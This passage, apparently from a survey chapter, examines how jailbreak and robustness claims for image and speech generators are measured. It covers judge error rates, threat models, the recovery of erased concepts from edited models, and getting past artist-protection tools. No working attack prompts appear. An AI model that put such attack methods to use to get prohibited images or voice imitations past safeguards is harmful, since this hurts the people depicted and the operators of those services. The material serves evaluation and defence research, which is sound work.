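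*Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (2025) measures some of these conditions separately, reporting how often attempts passed a text filter, how often they passed an image filter, and a CLIP score for how well the picture matched the text. This is better than a single figure, but separate averages don't show how many individual images met every condition. If 60% of images pass the filter and 60% match the request, the share that do both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

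The right criterion depends on the harm. The operator of a drawing app for children should use the second criterion, because a gory picture can upset a child whether or not anyone asked for it. The third is more informative when someone is trying to forge a picture of a specific person at a specific event, because a prohibited picture of something else is useless to them. The first mostly measures the filter, so it suits a paper about filters but can't support a claim that a model produces prohibited images.

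The third criterion also requires a record of the adversary's goal that is separate from the prompt, since an adversarial prompt may not state that goal openly. An image can match such a prompt closely and miss the goal, or the reverse. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore judge each output against the original request, even when an attack has rewritten the prompt. In the notation above, s(y) becomes s(y, g), where g is the goal.

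A model may have a low rate of prohibited output only because it often fails to draw what the prompt describes. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, compared two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five multimodal language models that generate images, all with their external safeguards switched off. On one set of prompts, 28% and 20% of the diffusion models' images were unsafe, against 30% to 61% for the others. The researchers also checked for damaged images, such as meaningless pixels or a picture of the prompt's own words, using 50 prompts with complicated wording. The diffusion models' images were damaged 80% and 66% of the time, against at most 4.5% for any other model. The safety classifier labelled 99.4% of the damaged images from unsafe prompts as safe.

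Leng and colleagues also replaced the offensive words in the 50 prompts with harmless ones. The rate of damage hardly changed, so the models were probably failing to understand the sentences rather than avoiding the subject. When the researchers translated another set of prompts into Chinese, both diffusion models had an unsafe rate of zero. Neither model was vulnerable to those prompts, but a later version that can read Chinese might be, even with the same safety training.

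Defences raise the same problem. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that a low rate of flagged images doesn't prove that the images still show the requested scene. The second criterion can't detect when the requested scene is lost, so a claim of resistance must also meet the separate condition on usefulness.

### The criterion and the judge

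A success criterion is a rule, such as "no open wounds". A person or program has to apply it to thousands of images, and that judge will make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues write s for the criterion and J for the judge. Test results are based on J's decisions, although people want to make claims about s.

The size of the resulting error depends on three numbers. The true rate α is the share of outputs that really are prohibited. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of prohibited outputs that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of permitted outputs that it wrongly flags. On average,

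reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose 1% of 1,000 images are prohibited, and a judge catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Prohibited images | Permitted images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 9 | 49.5 | 58.5 |
| Judge passes | 1 | 940.5 | 941.5 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The reported rate is 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate. The judge classifies about 95% of the images correctly, but about 85% of the images it flags are permitted. Prohibited images are so rare here that even a small error rate on permitted images produces more false flags than correct ones.

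This can hide real progress. If a defence halved the true rate to 0.5%, the reported rate would fall only from 5.9% to 5.4%, and even with a perfect defence it would be 5%. At high rates the same judge underestimates, reporting 56% when the true rate is 60%.

*Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found something similar when comparing automated judges with people on answers from multimodal language models rather than on generated pictures. For harmful prompts, a majority vote of the judges did fairly well, wrongly flagging 10% of the harmless answers and missing 18% of the harmful ones. For benign prompts, where harm was rare, the automated judges flagged 352 answers, about 7.8 times as many as people did.

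A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for α:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

With the numbers above, this gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 1%, which is the true rate. But when prohibited images are rare, a small error in the assumed false positive rate can change the estimate a lot. If the tester assumed 4% instead of 5%, the estimate would be 2.2%, and at 6% it would be negative. It's then more practical to have people check every flagged image, plus a sample of the others to estimate how many the judge missed.

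Using the same judge for two systems doesn't make the comparison fair either. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each, but the reported rates are 46% and 60%. These figures follow if the judge catches 76% of prohibited outputs and wrongly flags 16% of permitted ones for the first system, and catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second. Their real examples come from language models, but differences in style between image models could plausibly have the same effect.

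False positives are an even bigger problem when the tester is looking for the worst prompt. Suppose none of 1,000 prompts can produce a prohibited image. With one image per prompt and a 5% false positive rate, the judge will still mark about 50 prompts as successful. A search that keeps the highest-scoring prompts will therefore keep some whose images were misjudged, along with any that do produce prohibited images.

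### What the common judges look for

Judges disagree partly because they were built to detect different things. *InGuard* (2026) describes the image classifiers that most of these papers use. NudeNet detects nudity and body parts, the safety checker built into Stable Diffusion flags sexual content, and Q16 is a more general classifier trained on data about moral values. *InGuard* notes that covering other content, such as gore, requires separate evaluation or adaptation. Researchers also disagree about whether Q16 covers sexual content. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) says it does, but Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) leave Q16 out of the sexual-image test in *UnsafeBench* because they found that it doesn't cover such images.

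Two papers can also use the same classifier and mean different things by nudity. *Beyond the Safety Tax* counts exposed genitalia, breasts and buttocks. *SHIFT* (2026), in its test of inappropriate images, counts nine NudeNet labels that include exposed feet, armpits and belly, as well as anything that Q16 flags. A picture of someone walking barefoot on a beach could therefore count as a success for the adversary in *SHIFT* but not in *Beyond the Safety Tax*. NudeNet's confidence threshold also varies between papers. *SHIFT* sets it at 0.6, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* raises it to 0.8 because lower thresholds give too many false alarms.

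These choices can determine which attack looks strongest. Quaye and colleagues ran three classifiers on images generated from four collections of prompts, one written by people and three by language models. The table gives the share of images each classifier flagged.

| Collection of prompts | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion's filter | Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 41% | 15% | 18% |
| Machine-written, first set | 40% | 3% | 17% |
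| Machine-written, second set | 51% | 2% | 12% |
| Machine-written, third set | 31% | 36% | 12% |

The most successful collection is different for each classifier. The second machine-written set is the most successful according to NudeNet and the least successful according to Stable Diffusion's filter, although both are supposed to detect sexual content.

Judges sometimes agree much more closely than this. For violence, *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found a correlation of 0.943 between the safety scores from GPT-4o, a general multimodal model, and those from Q16, over a range of models and settings. This is good evidence that the two judges would mostly rank those settings in the same order, but it doesn't show that their rates are the same. The correlation would be perfect even if one judge's rates were always twice the other's.

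Using the same classifier within a safety method and to score its results creates a further bias. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) steers image generation with NudeNet, and its evaluation adds other judges because scoring with NudeNet alone would be circular. A method can learn to avoid what NudeNet detects without avoiding nudity. *DiSCO* reduces this risk by steering with pictures that people labelled. But it still uses NudeNet to choose which images need treatment and to score the final ones, so an unsafe image that NudeNet misses at first goes untreated and counts as safe.

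### How well judges agree with people

UnsafeBench, the broadest comparison in this group, contains about 10,000 real and AI-generated images in 11 categories, labelled by three of its authors. Qu and colleagues scored eight classifiers by F1, which combines the share of unsafe images caught with the share of flags that are correct, and runs from 0 to 1. GPT-4V, an early multimodal model from OpenAI, scored highest overall at 0.71. A popular combination, which flags an image if either Q16 or NudeNet does, scored 0.67 on the categories it covers.

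Performance varied a great deal by category, with GPT-4V scoring 0.85 on sexual images and 0.42 on hateful ones. In the hateful category, it wrongly flagged 43% of safe images and missed 14% of unsafe ones, while Q16 wrongly flagged 17% and missed 31%. Neither classifier is close to the judge in the worked example. GPT-4V's overall score also ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 depending on how the researchers worded the question.

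Newer judges do better, at least on their makers' own tests. *SingGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 of 0.91 over several sets of images for its best model, and 0.86 for the best earlier open model. It also reports that Llama Guard 3 Vision, a safety classifier, got almost none of the weapon pictures right, with an F1 of 0.0025. But that classifier's policy may allow pictures of guns, so the low score could reflect a different rule rather than a failure to recognise guns. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) supports this reading in general terms. It tested vision-language models on several policies and found that they overfit the policy they were trained on and failed to adapt to new ones.

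Some studies of generated images check their automated judge against people. Leng and colleagues chose their safety classifier because it had the highest agreement with human labels. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether images complied with a user's list of banned content. The model agreed with the majority of three experts in 84.2% of 120 cases and tended to be slightly stricter than they were. The paper calls this strictness desirable. That may be true in a filter, where wrongly blocking an image does little harm, but a strict judge inflates the adversary's measured success rate.

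Agreement of 84% is enough to distinguish a model that fails half the time from one that fails a tenth of the time, but not to measure a failure rate of 1%, because the judge's errors could be about 16 times as common as the failures. An agreement rate also doesn't separate false alarms from misses, as the correction formula requires.

Even the quality of a single judge is uncertain. The developers of the safety classifier ShieldGemma 2 reported an F1 of 64.2% on the sexual images in UnsafeBench. *KidsNanny* (2026) measured 76.7% for the same classifier and category, and suggests that the threshold, the wording of the instructions or the choice of test images may explain the gap. When a multimodal judge declines to assess an image, *Safe Few-Step Generation* and UnsafeBench both count the refusal as a verdict of "unsafe". This is sensible if the judge refuses only unsafe images, but it adds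 false alarms if the judge also refuses safe ones.

### When people disagree

All these figures use human labels as the ground truth, but people often disagree about what is unsafe. Even with written definitions, the three people who labelled UnsafeBench had an agreement score of only 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, collected ratings of 1,000 pairs of prompts and images from 637 people, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Agreement was 0.24 on a similar scale. They had picked images that divided earlier raters, so agreement on ordinary outputs should be higher. Modest differences between demographic groups accounted for some of the disagreement. Black raters tended to see more harm to themselves than White raters did, with a 57% chance of giving the higher score, where 50% would mean no difference.

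The same study compared three conventional judges on these images: people trained in a safety policy, and two classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. The trained people called 24% of the images unsafe, LlavaGuard 34% and ShieldGemma 25%. The judges often disagreed about which images were unsafe, even though the trained people and ShieldGemma had nearly the same total. All three agreed that only 9% of the images were unsafe and that 51% were safe, and they split on the other 40%. All three also missed many of the images that the diverse raters considered biased.

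Disagreement over whether an output is prohibited is not always due to judge error. If the policy bans open wounds and a classifier mistakes ketchup for blood, the classifier is wrong. But if two people disagree about whether a picture demeans a religious group, they may be applying different criteria, and a better classifier won't settle which one to use. The tester has to choose a criterion and state whose view it represents before measuring how well the judge applies it.

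### When the picture alone does not settle it

**Medical and artistic nudity.** A classifier that detects body parts can give the same label to a diagram of a breast examination and to pornography. A policy that allows the diagram and bans the pornography needs a criterion based on purpose or audience as well as the picture. The user often supplies that context, for instance by saying that the picture is for a medical textbook. That claim is part of the input c, and an adversary can make it too, so the set C has to include inputs that contain false claims.

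Artistic style also makes it hard to define prohibited output. Qu and colleagues call it an open question whether unsafe content remains unsafe in an artistic style, but they labeled their own images by content and intention alone. They then altered 17 realistic sexual or violent images to look like oil paintings or to form a grid. The classifiers they tested missed the content more often as the style became more artistic. These misses are errors under their labeling rule, but some would be correct verdicts under a policy that permits nudes in oil paintings.

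**Real people.** Sometimes a picture is prohibited only because of who is in it. Qu and colleagues mention the AI-generated sexual images of Taylor Swift that spread in January 2024. Even an unremarkable scene, such as a man being led out of a courthouse, can be harmful if the man is real and the event never happened. A judge has to recognise the person, decide how close a likeness must be to count, and know whether the person agreed. A classifier might recognise a celebrity, but it can't recognise a private person without a photograph for comparison, and no picture shows whether its subject consented. Imitating a voice raises the same question of consent. A test for this harm therefore needs the third success criterion, with the intended person recorded as part of the goal. Legal definitions of some kinds of imagery may differ from a company's policy.

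**Writing inside an image.** Recent image models can draw legible words, so a pleasant street scene may contain a slur on a shop sign. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) prompted five models to include offensive words and tested three ways of detecting the result. Of two detectors made for unsafe scenes, one flagged 6% to 16% of the images and the other 27% to 46%, depending on the image model. The third method, which used software to read the text and passed it to a classifier for toxic language, flagged 50% to 91%.

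The lowest of those figures is for SDXL, and it may not reflect a failure of the detector. SDXL is worse at drawing letters than the newer models, so some of its images may contain no readable insult. The study treats every requested word as offensive, which is true of the prompt but not necessarily of the image. However, Kumar and colleagues show misspelled words that a person still recognises as offensive but the classifier passes.

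Reading the words separately from the picture will miss some harmful outputs, even with better software. "Yellow fever" is the name of a disease, and it is harmless in a picture of a hospital. Kumar and colleagues point out that next to people of certain ethnic groups it can read as a crude sexual reference. The words and the picture each pass when checked alone, so detecting the problem requires a judge that considers both together.

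**Harm in combination.** An adversary can also collect outputs y₁ to yₖ that are each harmless alone but harmful together. Since s(y) = 0 for each of them, a model could satisfy the definition of resistance with δ = 0 and still provide the whole collection. Improving the judge would not help, because an output that is harmless in one collection and harmful in another has no correct verdict of its own.

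The definition can also apply the criterion to the whole collection. It then requires the probability that the collection is prohibited to stay at or below δ however the adversary chooses the k inputs, even if they choose each one after seeing the earlier outputs. This is much harder to achieve, because the system would have to keep a record of earlier requests and link those that one person makes from different accounts. Even then it would have no record of what the adversary has obtained elsewhere, so the guarantee can only cover combinations of the system's own outputs. Blocking every output that might form part of something harmful would avoid the problem, but it would also block many pictures and recordings that people want for ordinary reasons.

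## Text-to-image threat models: goals, capabilities and knowledge

A threat model specifies which outputs count as a success and which inputs belong to the set C, and the definition of resistance depends on both. Papers on image generators use very different threat models, so two claims that a model is "robust" may assume different adversaries, and one may be about a generator while the other is about a whole system.

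### What the adversary wants

The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by goal. An untargeted attack alters an ordinary prompt so that the picture no longer shows what the user asked for. A targeted attack is meant to get content such as nudity or violence past the safeguards. The survey links untargeted attacks to robustness and targeted attacks to safety, which roughly matches the division between stability and resistance.

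Other papers use "targeted" differently. In Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, a targeted attack is one with any predetermined outcome. Zhao and colleagues require the output to match a response chosen in advance. Turning "a red ball on the grass" into a picture of a particular car would be targeted by their definition, although a car breaks no rule. It is clearer to name the goal:

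- **Degrade the picture.** Any wrong or ugly result will do. People have little reason to spoil their own pictures, so this adversary needs some way to alter another person's prompt.
- **Steer it to a chosen subject.** The subject may be harmless, as with the car.
- **Obtain prohibited content.** The adversary is usually the user, and may want any prohibited picture or a specific one.
- **None.** An ordinary user means no harm and gets an unsafe picture anyway.

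*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev et al., 2025) formalizes such goals in a way that applies to any kind of prohibited content. A function L assigns labels to an image x, and the adversary succeeds if L(x) equals a required list of labels. The list may contain only "prohibited", or it may also specify photographic realism, good quality or the likeness of a particular person, and each added requirement makes success harder.

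*ART* (2024) focuses on ordinary users. It is a method for finding prompts that contain nothing malicious, harmful, illegal or biased but still produce unsafe images. Filters have trouble stopping these prompts because the text looks harmless. The prompts also put more people at risk than deliberate attacks do, since most users aren't trying to attack the model.

However, *ART* finds its prompts through an automated search aimed at a chosen category of harm, so its success rates of 56% to 63% on three open models don't estimate how often an ordinary user would see an unsafe picture. Estimating that would require a sample of the prompts people actually type. *ART* also collected over 15,000 prompts from a public gallery, but these aren't such a sample, because it found them by searching for 81 harmful keywords and kept only those whose images a detector flagged.

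Qi and colleagues labelled 8,585 prompts from this collection as attacks and used them to train their defence, SafeGuider. The same text can be innocent in one threat model and hostile in another, depending on the user's intent, so a filter that receives only the text can't distinguish the two cases.

*When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) models the attacker as a hostile user who wants one picture to combine several concepts, each harmless alone. The attacker makes natural requests and does not use optimised prompts or change the model.

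### What the adversary may do

In their survey, Zhang, Hu and colleagues divide changes to a prompt into edits to characters, words and whole sentences. They criticise attacks that add noise words or rewrite the whole prompt, because such changes are easy to notice. This objection is fair when the adversary is tampering with someone else's prompt. An adversary who writes their own prompt can use any text the system accepts, and only has to avoid detection by the filter.

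Adversaries of text-to-image models are also no longer limited to text, a restriction that Zhao and colleagues found reassuring in 2023. Many current systems accept images too, and one of the attackers in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* supplies harmless pictures and asks the system to combine them.

**Trying again.** Creţu and colleagues use the number of attempts an adversary needs as a measure of security. Their adversary chooses a prompting strategy, which is a probability distribution over prompts and starting noise. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

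1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

Q_α is the smallest n for which this chance reaches a chosen level α. With r = 1% and α = 95%, the adversary needs 299 attempts. The developer can then require

t₁ + t₂ × Q_α ≥ t_max,

where t₁ is the time needed to modify the model, t₂ is the time to make and check one picture, and t_max is a period the developer considers long enough. Creţu and colleagues suggest 20 years as an example. An adversary who leaves the model as it is has t₁ = 0. At ten seconds per picture, 299 attempts take about 50 minutes. To hold out for 20 years at that speed, r would have to be below about one in 21 million.

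Even that would overstate the protection if the adversary could run many copies at once. The formula also assumes a fixed strategy, but a person who learns from each refusal may do better on later attempts.

**Choosing the randomness.** A user who can set the random seed gains little over one who repeats the request, because each seed gives an ordinary draw. An adversary who directly controls the starting noise is more powerful, because they can pick noise that the model would almost never draw. The input is then a pair of prompt and noise, and in the model used by Creţu and colleagues, each pair gives exactly one picture. A low probability of prohibited output no longer helps if the adversary can find one pair that produces it and use that pair every time.

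Someone who runs the model can skip the text encoder and feed in an encoding directly. Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes each prompt as a 77-by-768 grid of numbers, but most possible grids correspond to no prompt. Adding noise to an encoding can therefore give the model an input that no text would produce. Some formal guarantees cover a region of the space of possible encodings rather than a list of prompts.

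Two studies use inputs of this sort to test concept erasure, which edits a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen subject or style. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary and adversarial prompts, encodings learned from pictures of the erased object, and starting noise calculated from such pictures. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) also adds noise during generation and gives the edited model pictures that the original model has partly generated.

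**Changing the weights.** No limit on a generator's output can withstand every change to its weights, because the adversary could replace it with another model altogether. Creţu and colleagues therefore ask how long a successful change takes. They argue that a defence for a model with public weights should make this about as much work as training a model from scratch, so that t₁ is close to t_max. A defence for a closed model should make Q_α very large. Closed weights can sometimes be changed too, since some providers let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights.

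### What the adversary knows

An adversary may know the generator's weights, how the defence works, what each filter decided, or only what the system returned. These don't always go together. For example, an adversary can have all the weights of a public image model but know nothing about the filter a company has put in front of it.

An attacker without access to a model's weights can still learn from filter decisions. If a service reports whether the prompt or the generated image caused a refusal, the attacker learns which filter to evade. Using the same message for every refusal reveals less. The attacker in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* knows neither the model's internals nor the thresholds of its safety filters.

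Papers often list access to the weights as knowledge, but it also brings capabilities, because anyone with a copy of the model can run it without filters, choose the noise and retrain it. SafeGuider's threat model shows why the two should be distinguished. Qi and colleagues assume an adversary with white-box access to the image model and full knowledge of the defences. SafeGuider checks the encoded prompt and, if it looks unsafe, alters the encoding before the generator uses it. Anyone running their own copy of Stable Diffusion could leave SafeGuider out. The threat model makes sense for a hosted service built on a public model, where the adversary can study the model and defences privately but has to send prompts through the guarded version.

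"Black-box" also has more than one meaning. In Weng and colleagues, the black-box adversary can't see the erased model's weights, so it prepares encodings or noise on the original model instead. Despite this limited knowledge, the adversary has unusually broad capabilities, because it can submit those encodings or that noise, which a service that accepts only text would not allow.

In *DiSCO*, "strictly black-box" describes the defender, which sits in front of a system and can only send prompts and look at the resulting pictures. Its main experiments use 1,439 prompts released by four earlier attack projects, some of which had white-box access to the models they attacked. Those prompts weren't designed against *DiSCO*, so the tests don't show how it would fare against someone who knows how it works. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) also evaluates its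 erasure method with existing attack protocols, and acknowledges that the method does not explicitly optimise for adversarial robustness. Reusing attacks makes comparison easier, but the evaluation then adopts the original assumptions about what the attacker knows.

### The generator or the system

*DiSCO* denotes the generator by G and the whole system by S, and tries to repair prompts that produce unsafe images despite the safeguards in S. Adding *DiSCO* to S therefore creates a new system with its own failure rate. The table lists what several works assume, using the same distinction between generator and system.

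| Work | Goal | What the adversary may do | What the adversary knows | Generator or system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Change what the picture shows | Make small spelling changes | Outputs | Generator |
| *ART* | None (an ordinary user gets an unsafe picture) | Write prompts that text detectors consider safe | Outputs | Generator |
| *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* | Combine harmless concepts in an unsafe picture | Make ordinary requests, with or without harmless images | Outputs | System |
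| Qi and colleagues (SafeGuider) | Get unsafe content past all defences | Write any prompt | Weights and defences | System |
| *DiSCO* | Get unsafe content that remains after all defences | Use prompts from earlier attacks | Depends on the earlier attack, but nothing about *DiSCO* | System |
| Creţu and colleagues | Obtain prohibited content, possibly with further requirements | Write any prompt and, with the weights, choose the noise and retrain | Outputs, or weights | Generator |
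| Weng and colleagues | Bring back an erased object | Supply prompts, encodings or starting noise | Weights of the erased model, or only of the original | Generator |
| Lu and colleagues | Bring back an erased object or style | Supply prompts, encodings or partly drawn pictures, and add noise | Weights | Generator |

SafeGuider and *DiSCO* both defend a system against unsafe content, but SafeGuider's threat model assumes that the adversary knows the defence, while *DiSCO*'s does not. A low attack success rate would therefore be stronger evidence of robustness for SafeGuider, provided that the attacks tested used that knowledge.

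### Which results imply which

Suppose two threat models share the same success criterion and limit δ, and differ only in the inputs they allow. If C₁ is contained in C₂, then

max over c in C₁ of Pr[s(y) = 1] ≤ max over c in C₂ of Pr[s(y) = 1].

A model that is resistant to every input in C₂ is therefore resistant to every input in C₁. For example, resistance to all prompts implies resistance to all correctly spelled prompts, but not the other way round.

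Many capabilities aren't nested like this, so a good result against an attacker with one capability is little evidence of robustness to an attacker with another. Lu and colleagues tested an erasure method called RECE with an attack that searches for prompts, and a classifier recognised the erased concept in 7.2% of the pictures, compared with 58.2% when the attack used learned encodings. Another method, STEREO, kept both figures below 7%, but the concept returned in 21.2% of cases when the edited model finished pictures that the original model had started.

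That last test gives the adversary a lot of help, because a partly drawn picture may already contain part of what the adversary wants. Starting noise calculated from a photograph raises the same problem. A model that reproduces an aeroplane from such noise may still be able to generate aeroplanes, or it may only be reconstructing the one in the photograph. These tests help show whether erasure removed a concept, but a threat model should also specify what someone who already has the picture would gain.

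More knowledge can't make an adversary less effective if their actions and number of attempts stay the same, because they can ignore it. Resistance against a white-box adversary therefore implies resistance against the corresponding black-box one. This ordering applies to the best attack available to each adversary, but a test measures only the attack that the researchers ran, so measured rates don't always follow it. When Weng and colleagues used starting noise calculated from pictures, together with an empty prompt, the erasure method UCE failed 94.9% of the time with access to the erased model and 95.2% without it. For another method, Receler, encodings learned on the original model brought the object back less often than plain text did (12.4% against 15.0%), even though anyone who can submit any encoding can submit the encoding of a plain prompt.

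Some adversaries have no fixed order at all. Compare a white-box adversary who gets 10 attempts with a black-box adversary who gets 1,000, on two imaginary models:

- Model A has a million possible prompts, and exactly one of them always gives gore. The weights reveal which one, but the outputs of the other prompts give no hint. The white-box adversary succeeds at once, and the black-box adversary has a 0.1% chance of finding the prompt.
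- Model B gives gore 1% of the time for every prompt, and knowing the weights doesn't help. The white-box adversary succeeds with a probability of about 10%, and the black-box adversary almost certainly succeeds.

Model A is safer against the adversary with many attempts and Model B is safer against the one who knows the weights, so a test against either adversary can't replace a test against the other.

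The adversary's knowledge doesn't matter if the definition covers every possible prompt. Suppose no prompt in C has more than a probability δ of producing prohibited output. Even an adversary who has read all the weights then has at most a 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ chance of succeeding in n attempts with fresh random noise. For δ = 0.01% and 1,000 attempts, that is about 9.5%. Knowledge matters when a definition or test limits the search, because it determines how quickly the adversary can find the worst prompts. Creţu and colleagues argue that nobody can currently prove or exhaustively test a text-to-image model's robustness to every possible prompt, so they measure the effort of particular adversaries.

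A robustness result can also carry over when the attacker's goal changes. A system that rarely shows any gore also rarely shows a gory knight on a drawbridge, since every success at the narrower goal is a success at the broader one. Resistance to the narrower goal is much weaker evidence of resistance to the broader one, because the system might show plenty of gore without knights. Results don't carry over this way between degrading a picture and obtaining a prohibited one, because neither goal includes the other.

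If the generator is resistant for every prompt, and the filters only block prompts or images or replace one prompt with another, the system is at least as resistant as the generator. This can fail if the system automatically generates another image after a refusal, because each new attempt is another chance to produce a prohibited image. Evidence that the system is resistant never establishes that the generator is resistant on its own.

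### One system under three threat models

A hypothetical drawing service bans graphic gore. It has a prompt filter, a generator with publicly available weights, and an image check that misses 2% of gory pictures. The operator accepts at most a 5% chance that any one person obtains a gory picture.

An ordinary user asks for 20 harmless pictures. The prompt filter blocks nothing, and the generator accidentally adds gore to one picture in 1,000. The image check blocks most of these, so one generated picture in 50,000 is gory and reaches the user.

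A hostile customer has found a prompt that always passes the filter and makes the generator draw gore half the time. The image check misses 2% of these pictures, so 1% of the attempts succeed.

Someone else downloads the generator and uses the same prompt without either filter. Half the attempts succeed.

| Adversary | Success per attempt | Chance of at least one success | Verdict at a 5% limit |
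|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 0.002% | 0.04% in 20 attempts | Acceptable |
| Hostile customer | 1% | 4.9% in 5 attempts, 95% in 299 | Acceptable only if the service allows no more than 5 attempts |
| Person with the weights | 50% | 50% in 1 attempt, 97% in 5 | Not acceptable |

All three verdicts are correct under the same success criterion. The operator could truthfully call the service safe for ordinary users, but could not call the generator resistant. Even the first verdict depends on setting the limit per person. If the service makes a million such pictures a day, about 20 will be gory.

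The second verdict depends on enforcement, because a customer who opens 60 accounts gets 300 attempts. Improving either filter wouldn't change the third. Creţu and colleagues reached similar conclusions about a real defence, removing images of children from training data. They found that current methods gave limited protection to models with closed weights and none to models with open weights.

### When the artist attacks the model

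Artists who don't want a model to copy their style can add faint noise to their pictures before putting them online. The noise is meant to make a generator perform badly when someone uses the pictures to edit or train it. *CAT* (2025) traces this idea to adversarial attacks on classifiers, and *My Art My Choice* (2023) explicitly models the protection as an attack on a black-box diffusion model. The artist is technically the attacker but is trying to stop the model's user, so a model that resists the noise is worse for the artist.

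The norm ball makes sense again here, because the altered input is a picture and the change should be too small to spoil it. In *Pixel is a Barrier*, Xue and Chen (2024) allowed changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the same limit as in the standard CIFAR-10 test. They measured the damage to edited pictures with FID, a score that rises as two sets of images become more different. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, which works on a compressed version of the picture, the changes raised FID from 44 to 178. For one stage of DeepFloyd IF, which works directly on pixels, FID hardly changed, from 85 to 82.

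Xue and Chen attribute the fragility of models like Stable Diffusion to the encoder that compresses the picture, and cite measurements in which it enlarged small changes up to tenfold. A model that works directly on pixels has no such encoder and is trained to remove noise. Xue and Chen also found that a strong pixel model could remove the protective noise from pictures so that other models could use them. One robust model can therefore weaken the protection against fragile ones. They tested existing ways of making the noise, mostly developed for Stable Diffusion and its relatives, so noise that works on pixel models may still be possible.

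Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) set out the full threat model in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. A forger wants new pictures in the artist's style, and succeeds if a human observer would judge them to be in that style. They assume, in the artist's favour, that all of the artist's online pictures carry protective perturbations. The forger fully controls the downloaded copies and how the model is trained on them.

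The forger has the advantage of moving second. The artist must choose one change δ that works against every training method, including methods that don't exist yet, while the forger sees the protected picture before choosing a method and needs only one that works. Hönig and colleagues found that Glaze, a popular protection tool, became much weaker when they used a different standard training script, even before they tried to get round it.

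They then tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of ten artists. Raters compared imitations made from protected pictures with imitations made from unprotected ones, judging quality and style separately. Simple combinations of existing image-processing tools bypassed all three protections, and the best imitations of protected art were as good as those made from unprotected art. The raters were online workers because most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part. Professional artists might notice differences that these raters missed, but Hönig and colleagues reply that ordinary viewers are also potential customers.

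"Robust" describes different things in this literature. Xue and Chen apply it to the model, *CAT* to the protective noise, and Hönig and colleagues to the forger's method. Robust noise helps the artist, while a robust model or forgery method harms the artist. Tools that protect voice recordings reverse the roles in the same way.

The makers of Glaze responded to the study with version 2.1, which protects against the specific attacks the study describes. Pictures that a forger had already downloaded kept the older protection.

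## Text-to-speech threat models: content, voice and consent

An adversary can attack a text-to-speech model G(t, r) through either of its two inputs, the script t and the reference recording r. The script can make the model produce speech with prohibited content. The recording can come from someone who never agreed to the use of their voice, or an adversary can alter it so that the model imitates the wrong person.

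| Threat | Input the adversary uses | What counts as success | What the output alone can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The script | Prohibited words, or a prohibited way of saying them | Who asked for the reading, and why |
| Voice | Someone else's recording | The voice of a person who has not agreed | Whether the person agreed |
| Sabotage | A slightly altered recording | A voice other than the one people hear in the recording | Whose voice the user meant to supply |

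Speech engineers usually mean something else by robustness.

### What speech engineers call robustness

To a speech engineer, a robust model reads the whole script without skipping, repeating or inventing words, and still does so when the reference recording is noisy. The usual measure is the word error rate. A speech recogniser transcribes the output, and the tester counts the differences between the transcript and the script:

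word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

S, D and I are the numbers of wrong, missing and extra words, and N is the number of words in the script. If a model reads "a red ball on the grass" as "a red red ball on grass", it has added one word and dropped another, so its error rate is 2/6, or 33%. Enough extra words can push the rate above 100%.

Newer models are in some ways worse at this. As King (2025) explains in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, older systems used hand-written rules to convert, for example, "£1.99" to "one pound ninety nine". Some recent systems have dropped most of that processing. They also sample their output at random, so they occasionally make audible errors that older systems didn't.

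One remedy is to force the model to work through the script strictly in order. The model in *Continuous Autoregressive Modeling with Stochastic Monotonic Alignment for Speech Synthesis* (Lin and He, 2025) does this. Its word error rate was 2.83%, compared with 6.04% for VALL-E, an earlier model about ten times its size. The two models also represent sound differently, so the strict ordering may not explain the whole gap.

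In *RobustSpeechFlow*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to steer away from copies of its training examples that they had altered to repeat or omit a passage. The model's word error rate on Seed-TTS-eval, a standard test, fell from 1.44% to 1.38%. On a more varied test of their own, the character error rate fell from 0.48% to 0.35% in English and from 0.81% to 0.57% in Korean.

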